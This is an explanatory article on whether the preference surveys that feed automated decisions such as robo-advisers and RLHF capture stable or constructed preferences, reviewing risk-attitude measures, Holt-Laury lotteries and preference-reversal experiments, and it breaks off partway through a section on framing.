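# Do preference surveys used for automated decisions measure stable preferences or constructed ones?

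## What preference surveys ask and how automated systems use the answers

To learn what people want, a preference survey asks them questions such as which of two options they would take, how much they would pay for something, or how well a description fits them. Economists and psychologists have long used such surveys to describe populations. Automated systems use the answers to make decisions for the respondents or in their name, which gives an old dispute about what the answers measure practical importance. One view is that people have preferences before anyone asks, and a good question measures them. The other is that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. Much of the evidence comes from attitudes to risk, because researchers have measured them so often.

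In a hypothetical case, a woman of 35 opens a retirement account with a robo-adviser, an automated investment program. She fills in an online questionnaire about her goals, income and savings, and rates her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. She wavers between 5 and 6 and ticks 6. The program builds a portfolio from her answers and then manages it, possibly for decades. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers, a public guide from the US securities regulator, describes much the same arrangement and adds that in many cases clients are responsible for updating their information. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff also observed that such advice may be based primarily or even solely on the questionnaire.

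Some firms do check the answers. Wealthfront, a robo-adviser, explains on its client help page *How did you create the questionnaire to determine my risk score?* that it asks only the questions it needs, checks whether a client's answers about risk are consistent, and compares the client's projected retirement income with projected spending. But a consistency check within one sitting can't show whether the client would give the same answers next month.

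### Terms

A preference is an ordering of options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher and, other things equal, chooses it. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state or show a preference, such as asking for a rating, a choice or a price. A person's risk attitude is how willing they are to take an uncertain option when a safer one exists.

Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk Preference* that psychologists usually use "risk" to mean rewarding activities that could end in loss or harm, such as drug use, whereas economists more often mean payoffs that vary widely, even if nobody can lose anything. Psychologists tend to favour self-report measures, in which people describe their own willingness to take risks. Economists tend to favour behavioural measures, in which people perform a task, usually a series of choices between lotteries, and the researcher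 infers their attitude to risk from their choices. Both kinds include many different measures. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) gathered 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running surveys.

Three statistics recur in arguments about such measures. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's answers that is not random error. The test-retest correlation is the correlation between the same people's answers to the same question at two times. It estimates reliability when the gap is too short for anyone to change, but over a longer gap, real change also lowers it. Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree about the same people. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, which covers three measures of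 attitudes to uncertainty, repeats the rules of thumb that 0.5 is the lowest acceptable correlation between two measures of the same thing and that 0.8 is good evidence that a single measure holds steady over a week or two.

Mata and colleagues point out that test-retest correlation measures whether people keep their rank relative to one another. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that their answers stayed the same. If every client's answer fell by two points after a market crash, the correlation would be 1, but a program that assigns portfolios by the number ticked would now have the wrong portfolio for everyone.

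### The scale from 0 to 10

The best-known self-report measure is a single survey question. Respondents rate whether they are "generally a person who is fully prepared to take risks" or someone who tries to avoid them, on a scale from 0 ("not at all willing to take risks") to 10 ("very willing to take risks"). The question specifies no stakes or probabilities. In *Individual Risk Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) analysed the answers of the 22,019 people in the 2004 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that began in 1984 and returns to the same households. Of these, 72 left the question blank. The most common answer was 5, about 7 percent chose 0, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was about 2.4 points.

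Nearly everyone can answer a survey question about risk, but they may not all have a preference to report. Someone who answers 5 may be moderately willing to take risks, or may never have thought about it and simply picked the middle of the scale.

Dohmen and colleagues tested whether people's answers on the scale predicted their choices. They recruited a separate sample of 450 adults, had them answer the question at home, and more than twenty minutes later offered them a table of 20 choices. Each row set the same lottery, an even chance of 300 euros or nothing, against a sure payment that rose from 0 to 190 euros in steps of 10. Participants had a one in seven chance of being paid according to one of their choices. Those who had given higher numbers on the scale required larger sure payments to give up the lottery, even after the researchers controlled for sex, age, height and many other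 characteristics. This is decent evidence that the scale measures some real difference between people, but the relationship holds on average, which is not enough for a program managing one person's account.

People also have very different things in mind when they answer. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people in Germany the question, then had them explain their answers and describe the biggest risks they had taken in the past year. Respondents mentioned investments, relationships and traffic most often, and specific risks included cycling, surgery, moving house and divorce. Most said they had drawn on their own experience or behaviour. The investor's answer of 6 may therefore reflect how she feels about riding her motorcycle more than how she feels about investing her savings. Dohmen and colleagues found that the general question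 was the best all-round predictor of risky behaviour, but that questions about a specific area of life better predicted behaviour in that area. This is a reason for a financial program to use the financial version.

Even a good question yields a fairly imprecise single answer. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate the average reliability of self-rated willingness to take risks at about 0.6. If that holds for the German scale, the random error in an answer has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points (2.4 times the square root of 0.4), which is larger than the gap between the two boxes the investor was deciding between.

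### The list of lotteries

The standard behavioural measure comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Participants see ten rows and choose option A or option B in each. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60. Option B, the riskier option, pays $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher prize is 10% in row 1 and rises by 10 percentage points with each row, reaching 100% in row 10. The experimenter then picks one row at random and pays out on the participant's choice in that row.

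Almost everyone should start with A and end with B, and the information lies in where they cross over. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, compares expected values, that is, each prize multiplied by its probability and then added up:

- Row 4, option A: 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76
- Row 4, option B: 0.4 × $3.85 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $1.60
- Row 5, option A: 0.5 × $2.00 + 0.5 × $1.60 = $1.80
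- Row 5, option B: 0.5 × $3.85 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $1.975

Option A's expected payoff is 16 cents higher than option B's in row 4 and about 18 cents lower in row 5. A risk-neutral person therefore makes four safe choices and switches to B at row 5. Anyone who still chooses A in row 5 gives up expected money for safety, as about two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants did.

To turn a count of safe choices into a number that a model can use, economists assume a shape for the value people place on money. The usual one is constant relative risk aversion:

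u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Here x is the payoff, u(x) is its value to the person, and r is the parameter to estimate. When r = 1, the natural logarithm of x replaces the formula. A person is risk-neutral if r is zero, risk-averse if it is positive, and risk-seeking if it is negative.

Someone who makes six safe choices prefers A in row 6 and B in row 7. Those choices place r between 0.41 and 0.68, and the list can't narrow it further. At r = 0.5, for example, value is proportional to the square root of the payoff. In row 6, option A then scores 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.35 and option B scores 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.30, so she chooses A. In row 7 the scores are 1.37 and 1.47, so she chooses B. If r were below 0.41, she would already choose B in row 6, and if it were above 0.68, she would still choose A in row 7.

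Changing the choice in one row moves the whole range. The table gives Holt and Laury's ranges for four to eight safe choices and the share of low-stakes lists with each count. The last column applies the formula to a new decision, using the midpoint of each range to calculate the sure sum that the person would value as much as a coin toss that pays $10 or $100.

| Safe choices | Range of r | Share of lists | Sure sum equal to the coin toss |
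|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | $55 |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | $49 |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | $42 |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | $35 |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | $28 |

If a person hesitates in row 6 and picks B instead of A, she makes five safe choices instead of six, and a system acting for her would turn down a $45 offer that it would otherwise have accepted. One-choice shifts like this are common. Many of Holt and Laury's participants completed the low-stakes list twice in one session, with a high-stakes list for real money in between. Almost half made the same number of safe choices both times, and about as many moved by one. The group average hardly changed, which was what Holt and Laury needed, but a system that serves one person can't rely on the average.

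Another weakness of the formula is that it predicts the same choices when every prize is multiplied by the same factor, because the factor cancels out. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid in cash, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0. At 90 times the original prizes, it reached 7.2, though only 18 people took part. Multiplying hypothetical prizes made little difference. An r estimated from two-dollar prizes, or from large hypothetical ones, would therefore probably understate how cautious the same person is with her pension.

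### From one answer to a decision

Investment advice is one of several uses. For organ allocation, researchers ask people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney and train a model to reproduce their judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers pay annotators to compare pairs of responses, train a second model to predict their choices, and then tune the chatbot to score well with that model. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) considers how designers might calibrate AI agents to a user's attitude to risk when the agents buy or book things on the user's behalf.

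These systems differ in almost everything except one assumption, that a person's answer is a true reading of that person. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, set out the standard formal version. Each person has a utility function u, which gives every option a score. Shown two options x and x′, the person's response R is

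R(x, x′) = 1 if u(x) > u(x′), and 0 otherwise

where 1 means choosing x. The system collects responses and works backwards to u. The formula contains three separate claims. There is a u, so a preference exists before the question. R depends on u and on nothing else, so the question captures the preference, whatever its wording or the order of the options. And u carries no date, so the preference will last until the system acts on it. Many working systems relax the second claim by allowing for random slips, but they generally keep the other two. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reviews projects that train AI on moral judgments, and the 2025 study finds that standard elicitation takes stable preferences for granted.

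Each claim can fail while the others hold. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on RLHF, describes annotators who must rate a chatbot's routine greeting. They give a number because the task requires one, but they may have no preference behind it, in which case the number is a non-attitude. Capture fails in another of the paper's examples, where one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may have firm views and repeat them consistently for years, so a high test-retest correlation would not expose the problem. A preference may also not last. The investor may sincerely answer 6, then have a child and just as sincerely answer 3.

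Most systems collect only one answer per person, which doesn't show whether that person would answer differently another day, or why. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that developers of ethical AI tools almost always give their surveys once. They imagine a doctor who puts spreading resources equally across hospitals ahead of treating the most patients, then says the opposite the next day although nothing relevant has changed. The second answer reveals the inconsistency but not its cause. The doctor may have no settled view, may have made a mistake on one of the two days, or may have reconsidered overnight.

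The timing and wording of repeat questions can help explain why a person's answers differ. A change in the person's life is unlikely to explain a reversal within the hour. If the answers agree this month and differ five years later, real change is a more likely explanation. The hardest pattern to interpret is when two equivalent wordings each get a steady answer, but the answers conflict. Someone who believes in stable preferences will conclude that at least one wording is faulty and look for the better one, while someone who thinks people construct their preferences may doubt that a better one exists.

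## Theories of what an answer reports

### The standard economic view

In standard economic theory, each person has a ranking of all the options they might face, and every choice reveals part of it. The ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold for a finite list of options, a utility function can represent the ranking by giving each option a score, and the person always picks the option with the higher score.

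On this view, eliciting a preference is much like weighing something. A clerk can find the heavier of two parcels by putting them on opposite pans of a balance or by weighing each one separately on a sliding scale. Both methods give the same order because each parcel has a weight. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) uses this comparison in *The Construction of Preference* to explain procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ordering of options. A direct choice is like the balance and a price or rating is like the sliding scale, so both should rank the options alike.

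Economists who use the theory often claim only that people behave as if they consulted a ranking in their heads. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, the economist Charles Plott concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but explains that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That is a better reason to use the theory for predicting market prices than for managing one person's savings with a program.

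### Preferences made while answering

Slovic opens his paper with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and Thaler had used in 1990 to illustrate three views of preference. The first umpire calls pitches as they are, just as people might know their preferences directly, the way they know the multiplication table. The second calls them as he sees them. On this view, people have preferences the way they have a body temperature, and report them as best they can, perhaps with some bias. The third umpire says "they ain't nothing till I call them," just as people might have no preference until someone asks. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence best fitted this third view, and Slovic agrees.

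Slovic's main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. He wonders in what sense a preference exists if people's ranking of the options depends on how the researcher asks.

He argues that people have no "master list" of preferences to read from when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes or surgical treatments. They work out an answer on the spot, using a method that depends on the task. When pricing an attractive gamble, they tend to start from the largest prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When choosing, they may simply take the option that is better on the most important attribute. They may also ignore whatever the options have in common, or bring in new considerations that favour the option they already lean towards.

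If Slovic is right, a survey on an unfamiliar subject can't be neutral. He discusses surveys that ask people how much they would pay for cleaner air or protected wetlands, which few respondents have ever had to price. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had argued in 1993 that the designers of such surveys work as architects rather than archaeologists, because they help respondents build a value instead of uncovering an existing one. The quality of the answer then depends on the quality of that process, and a designer who thinks the survey only measures existing values will probably not take much care over it.

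A theory of construction need not treat the mind as faulty. In *Attitude Construction*, Schwarz argues that people evaluate things in order to act, and that a useful evaluation has to respond to the situation. He suggests that theories of enduring attitudes appeal to us partly because observers like to explain people's behaviour by their dispositions. He claims that construction can account for the core findings about attitudes without assuming that enduring attitudes exist. If he is right, psychologists don't need enduring attitudes to explain those findings, but people might still have them.

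### Two meanings of "constructed"

Part of the dispute comes from the word "constructed". Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, distinguish two claims that researchers make when they use it. One is that a preference changes from one context to another. The other is that a person calculates the preference while judging or choosing, instead of recalling it.

Whether people calculate an answer when asked is separate from whether their answer changes with context. Most people have to work out 17 times 24, but they will get 408 whenever they are asked, whether the question is in words or figures. By contrast, a man may have known for decades that he likes soup in winter and salad in summer, so his preference changes with the season even though he doesn't calculate it.

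Warren and colleagues say that whether preferences are constructed depends on what "constructed" means. If it means sensitive to context, preferences are always constructed, because context influences nearly every part of judgment and choice. For instance, people's goals affect what they prefer, and those goals vary a great deal with context. If it means calculated, they say many preferences are constructed, to a degree that depends on people's goals, mental limits and experience.

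Even if all preferences are sensitive to context, this counts against the standard view of stable preferences only when they respond to things that shouldn't matter. An economist can accept that an investor wants less risk after losing her job, since her circumstances have changed and the same portfolio now means something different to her. It is harder to accept that she wants less risk because the questionnaire asked for a rating instead of a choice. People may disagree about which things should matter.

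An answer that someone works out while taking a survey can still be a sound basis for an automated decision. An investor who works out her tolerance for losses from her income, her age and her memory of the last crash will probably reach a similar answer next month. Her answer is less reliable if she bases it on the survey's wording or response options, because it could change when they do.

### How long a constructed preference lasts

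Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested what happens to a constructed preference after a decision. They had 28 students rate features of a job, including the commute, the office, the salary and the vacation. The students then chose between two invented job offers, each good on two of these four features and poor on the other two. They rated the features again after choosing, and once more a week later.

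Students' importance ratings shifted to favor the job they had chosen. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average rating fell from 5.7 to about 4.6 for features on which the chosen job did badly, and rose from 5.7 to 5.9 for those on which it did well. Students who had picked the job with the long commute, for example, now thought that commutes mattered less. After a week the two averages were about 4.8 and 5.2, so the gap had shrunk from 1.3 points to 0.4. Ratings of how desirable each feature was also no longer differed significantly from their starting level. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift in desirability ratings faded within 15 minutes.

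Simon and colleagues conclude that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions. But with only 28 students, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that preferences fully returned to their earlier state, and the importance students gave to the chosen job's drawbacks had barely recovered.

A week after the job choice, the students' ratings had returned to about where they started, which seems odd if people have no preferences until someone asks. The students may have had fairly stable preferences all along, which the choice temporarily distorted. But the questions a week later were the same as the first ones, whereas the questions straight after the decision referred to the two job offers. The students may therefore have constructed similar answers both times because they were answering the same questions. The experiment can't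 separate these explanations.

### Stable dispositions under a changing surface

By 2007, even some researchers known for showing that preferences are constructed thought the field had overstated the idea. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that people also have inherent preferences, which exist before anyone tests them and may even concern things no one has made yet. He expects these preferences to matter most when people actually experience something, because they then have fewer comparisons and reference points in view.

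Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree, but prefer to speak of dispositions. A child who has never eaten chocolate can't, in the usual sense, prefer it to broccoli. The child may still have a disposition towards sweet food, which becomes a preference for chocolate once the child has tasted both. Similarly, someone may have wanted lifelike video games for years without having any view on motion-sensing controllers. The disposition is stable, but people translate it into a preference for a particular product when they choose, and the setting can influence the result.

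To combine the two parts, they cite a formula that Tversky and Simonson published in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here x is an option and S is the context, such as the other options on offer. V is the total value that determines the choice, v(x) is the option's value to the person in any context, g(x, S) is what the context adds or takes away, and θ is the weight of the context. If θ is zero, the formula reduces to the standard economic view. If v is the same for every option, the choice depends only on the effects of context.

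Suppose the investor from the hypothetical case values a cautious portfolio at 5 and a bold one at 4, whatever the context. The questionnaire shows a chart of rising share prices, which adds 3 to the bold portfolio and nothing to the cautious one. If θ is 0.5, the bold portfolio scores 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 and she picks it. She will pick it again next month if the page still has the chart. Kivetz and colleagues make the general point that what looks like a stable preference may be one that people keep rebuilding in the same context.

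They add that the stable part can itself change slowly, as people learn or tire of things, and that a passing influence can affect how it develops. So a preference can change without being a constructed one.

Critics of Simonson doubted that he had added much. *Preference construction and preference stability*, another reply from 2008, argues that stable preferences were never incompatible with theories of construction and that the notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear. These criticisms have some merit. Kivetz and colleagues themselves quote a leading constructionist paper of 1998 as saying that people have firm and stable preferences for some objects, though they think its authors and others mention this briefly and then forget it. They also admit that it is currently hard to test whether an inherent or a constructed preference underlies a particular choice. When Simonson immediately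 liked a pillow, he may have had a dormant taste for it, or something about the shop may have influenced him without his noticing. The formula does not help a researcher who sees only one context, because any value of V is then compatible with many combinations of v and g.

### Whether experience uncovers a preference or builds one

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott offers a different explanation for inconsistent answers: people need practice to find out what they want. He calls this the discovered preference hypothesis. According to Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden's *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory* (2001), the hypothesis is that people have coherent underlying preferences, but experiments may not reveal them unless participants have enough opportunity and incentive to discover which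 actions best satisfy those preferences.

Some evidence fits Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* describes an experiment in which 62 people repeatedly made similar risky decisions, saw the consequences and had good reason to think about their choices. Over time they became more sensitive to the probabilities, as the hypothesis predicts.

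Cubitt and colleagues worry that Plott's hypothesis seems to protect expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, from contrary evidence. A defender can always reply that the participants needed more practice or more money. Cubitt and colleagues propose working out which confounding effects the hypothesis implies and looking for designs that control for them. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) says that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman rejected the hypothesis outright. Sugden also notes that Kahneman and Tversky had earlier made a similar argument, writing that people would normally correct their departures from expected utility theory if they could.

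Even if Plott is right, a company's one-off questionnaire may not measure the preferences people would eventually discover. Someone opening a retirement account, for example, has had little practice at investing and gets no feedback before ticking a box.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, expect the same improvement with practice but explain it differently. In their account, beginners construct their preferences, while experienced buyers mostly rely on what they have learned. For example, a man buying his first baby stroller isn't sure whether weight is good because it makes a stroller stable or bad because it makes it hard to steer. A mother who has owned a heavy stroller knows that she wants a light one and how much that matters to her.

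To test this, the researchers had 39 students make 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens from a set of six, and then rate all six. They counted a violation whenever a student chose one oven but later rated another in the same trio higher. The share of violations fell from 60 percent in the first six choices to 49 percent in the last six. Choosing at random would produce violations about two thirds of the time, so the early choices were not far from random by this measure. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, which may account for some of the improvement.

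In Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment, 84 students compared unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the reward for listening. One group first practised on choices with real trade-offs, and another on easy choices where one noise was plainly the worse deal. The students who practised on easy choices later felt surer of their preferences than those who had faced trade-offs, although the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of violations. Asking people how sure they are is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether they have a settled preference.

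Both accounts predict steadier answers with practice, but they differ on the effect of a misleading start. It should make no difference in the long run if experience uncovers a preference that was there all along, but it may have a lasting effect if experience builds the preference. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* provides some evidence of a lasting effect from decoys, which are options that are clearly worse than one of the main options but not clearly worse than the other. A decoy tends to attract people to the option that beats it. In this study, decoys also affected how much weight people learned to give each attribute, and the effect carried over into a later choice task.

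This favours the view that people build their preferences rather than discover them, though Plott could fairly reply that a couple of tasks don't show what happens in the long run. It also means constructed preferences don't always fade as quickly as they did in the job experiment, so a badly designed questionnaire might shape what a client wants afterwards.

### Questions without a ready answer

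The decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff proposed in *Value Elicitation* (1991) that the right theory depends on where a question falls along a range. At one end, people have articulated values, so they can state a preference as soon as someone asks. This is most likely when the topic is familiar, the consequences are few and the person has experienced them. At the other end, people have only basic values, such as wanting to be safe or to treat others fairly, and have to work out what these imply. In between, they have thought through some aspects of the question but not others.

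On this account, a choice between tea and coffee reliably reveals an existing preference, while a risk score from 0 to 10 does so less reliably. Someone deciding which of two strangers should receive a kidney is likely to have firm basic values but no ready answer. Slovic, Hoeffler and Ariely could probably accept most of this, but a survey designer would still have to find out how settled a particular person's preference is on a particular question.

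The political scientist Philip Converse suggested in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many respondents have no attitude to report. He used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, yet the correlation between answers four years apart was about as high as between answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, it should have been lower over the longer gap. Converse concluded that some respondents had firm views and the others gave more or less random answers, known as non-attitudes.

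A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude because the person has reasons for it, even if they only just thought of them. In principle, constructed answers should shift in a predictable direction when the context changes, while non-attitudes should vary randomly. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a person with no view may tick the middle box every time out of habit.

### What each account predicts

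The table compares the accounts on four tests. Some entries are inferences because not every author discussed all four. Fischhoff's view has no row because it is about which of the other accounts applies to which questions.

| Account | Same question asked later | Equivalent question in another format | Practice | Unfamiliar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ordering | Same answer, apart from slips, unless tastes or circumstances change | Same order of options | Fewer slips | Same as for familiar subjects |
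| Constructed while answering | Similar answer if the context is the same | Order may change in a predictable direction | Helps if people settle on one method | Strongest effects of wording and format |
| Inherent preference plus context | Slow drift, with temporary shifts when the context changes | Partial agreement | Direct experience brings out the inherent part | Dispositions give a direction, and context supplies the details |
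| Discovered preference | Unsteady at first, then steady | Disagreement that fades with experience | Answers converge on a preference that already existed | First answers are a poor guide |
| Built through practice | Unsteady at first, then steady | Disagreement that shrinks | Answers settle, perhaps where early choices led | First answers are a poor guide |
| Non-attitude | Random, or the same out of habit | No agreement beyond chance and habit | No effect unless the person forms a view | Common |

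Asking the same question again is the easiest of these tests to run and the least informative, because different explanations can predict the same result. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and 800 give the same answer both times. This could happen if 600 have firm views and 400 answer at random, since half of the 400 would match by chance, giving 600 + 200 = 800. It could also happen if all 1,000 have firm views but tick the wrong box about 11 percent of the time, since the chance of two matching answers is then 0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11, or about 80 percent.

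A third round doesn't distinguish the two populations, since about 700 people would give the same answer three times in either case. The results first differ in the fourth round, after which about 150 people in the mixed group would have answered yes twice and no twice, compared with about 60 if everyone has a firm view and sometimes slips. Statistical models that separate noise from preference use differences of this kind.

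Repeating the survey any number of times would not rule out construction. All 1,000 people could be working out their answers afresh from the same page each time, and their answers would look steadier the more closely each round resembled the last. To tell whether the preferences are stable or constructed, a researcher has to change something that would make no difference to a person with a stable preference, such as asking for a price instead of a choice.

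## Experiments that change the question

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Someone with a stable preference between two bets should put a higher price on the one they would rather play. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as the following:

- Safer bet: a 99 percent chance to win $4 and a 1 percent chance to lose $1
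- Long shot: a 33 percent chance to win $16 and a 67 percent chance to lose $2

Both bets have an expected value of about $3.95, so a person could sensibly prefer either. Suppose a woman would rather play the safer bet, and would sell it for $3.50 but no less. The long shot is worth less to her, so she should accept less than $3.50 for it. If her lowest price for it is $6, she has ranked the safer bet higher when choosing but the long shot higher when pricing. This preference reversal violates procedure invariance, because choosing and pricing are both ways to find out which bet is worth more to her, yet they give opposite orders.

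In the main experiment, 173 male students chose between the two imaginary bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73 percent) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 percent of the students never made it. Indifference doesn't explain the results, because students rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they later reversed as in the other pairs.

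Careless mistakes don't explain them either, at least not simple ones. The table shows how the answers divided among the four possible patterns.

| | Higher price on the safer bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

Suppose that a share p of the answers come from a real preference for the safer bet, and that students slip at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. It follows that

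p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no value of p fits the results.

This calculation assumes that pricing errors are equally likely whichever bet the student prefers. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe a rival explanation from 1986 without this assumption. Someone who is unsure what the bets are worth can overprice a bet with a $16 prize by much more than one with a $4 prize, so imprecise preferences could make errors more common in one direction than the other.

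Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people attend to different things when choosing between bets and when pricing them. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. Students chose the safer bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and 34 percent of the time when the safer bet did. The size of the losses did not affect the prices students put on the bets. The size of the long shot's prize, relative to the safer bet's, affected these prices but not their choices.

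These students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for, and they reversed their preferences less often. Selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices were close to expected value. The wording of the price question seems to matter a good deal, although the bets also differed between the two experiments.

Another 14 students played for real money, after careful instructions and three rounds of each question. Six reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so in some. The experimenter then pressed these eleven to change their answers. Six agreed after a little persuasion, three agreed only when the experimenter explained how someone could exploit them, and two refused. In the example above, a dealer could sell the woman the long shot for $6, swap it for the safer bet, which she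 prefers, and buy that back for $3.50. She would be $2.50 poorer and have no bet, and the dealer could start again. The nine who changed their answers apparently accepted that the answers ought to match, but they needed an argument before they made them match.

### Real stakes

Students answering imaginary questions may not try very hard. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, therefore repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran it with a roulette wheel. People played with chips they had bought, and the 44 who finished included seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. Players chose the safer bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 percent) they later put a higher price on the long shot. They chose the long shot 255 times, and in only 25 of those cases (10 percent) did they later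 put a higher price on the safer bet.

Gamblers might ask high prices simply because they want to play their bets. To check this, Lichtenstein and Slovic also included unfavourable bets, which most players would pay to avoid. A wish to play would make the predicted reversal less likely with these bets, but in 76 percent of the cases where players chose the long shot, they would also have paid more to get rid of it than to get rid of the other bet. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers had to set aside 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly ones in which players had priced one of the two bets as if it were favourable.

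The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, expected preference reversals to vanish or at least shrink under stronger incentives and stricter controls. They paid one group of students a flat fee and let another play for real money. Students who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 56 percent of the time on flat pay and 70 percent of the time with real stakes.

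Some researchers have taken this to mean that incentives make reversals worse, but that depends on whether one counts reversals as a share of safer-bet choices or simply totals them. Students playing for money chose the safer bet 99 times, compared with 127 for those who weren't, so they had fewer opportunities to make the predicted reversal. The number of reversals was nearly the same, at 69 and 71. Incentives didn't remove the effect, and they probably didn't strengthen it much.

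### Wrong prices or circular choices

A person who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other may have priced a bet too high or too low, or her preferences may be circular, so that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated these explanations by adding a sure sum of money as a third option. They took cases where the sum fell between her two prices and looked at whether she chose the money or the bet when offered each bet against it.

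Suppose the woman who chose the safer bet, but priced it at $3.50 and the long shot at $6, now chooses between each bet and a sure $3.75. Her prices imply that she should take the $3.75 over the safer bet and the long shot over the $3.75. The table lists the four possible results and the approximate share of reversals that Tversky and colleagues attributed to each.

| Money or long shot? | Money or safer bet? | Explanation | Share of reversals |
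|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Money | She overpriced the long shot | Two thirds |
| Money | Safer bet | She overpriced the long shot and underpriced the safer bet | Just under a fifth |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet | Well under a tenth |
| Long shot | Money | Her choices are circular | A tenth |

Most reversals therefore came from prices that conflicted with people's own choices. Loomes and Pogrebna have reservations about the exact split. The payment scheme rewarded people only for pricing the bets in the right order, so they had little reason to state exact amounts. Testing with a fixed sum of money can also miss circular choices that a different sum would reveal.

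Tversky and colleagues explain the overpricing by scale compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to information in the same units as their answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, and probabilities are harder to convert into dollars, so prizes count for more in pricing than in choosing. This fits Slovic's view that people start from the largest prize and adjust too little. Scale compatibility also accounts for a similar reversal that Tversky and colleagues found with payments at different dates. The Las Vegas report suggests an everyday example, a used-car buyer who gives too much weight to the asking price and too little to the mileage when deciding on a counter-offer.

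In a rival account, people combine the information differently in each task rather than giving it different weight. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared the prices people put on bets with their ratings of how attractive the bets were. Under some conditions, they could describe the ratings by adding a value for the prize to a value for its probability, and could describe the prices by multiplying the same two values. If Mellers and colleagues are right, people may have quite stable views about money and chance but no single way of turning them into a preference between bets.

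### The same options in other words

Framing experiments keep the task the same and change only the description. This avoids an objection to experiments that compare choosing with pricing, where a defender of stable preferences might argue that people misunderstand one of the two tasks. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, asked 152 people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the first program.

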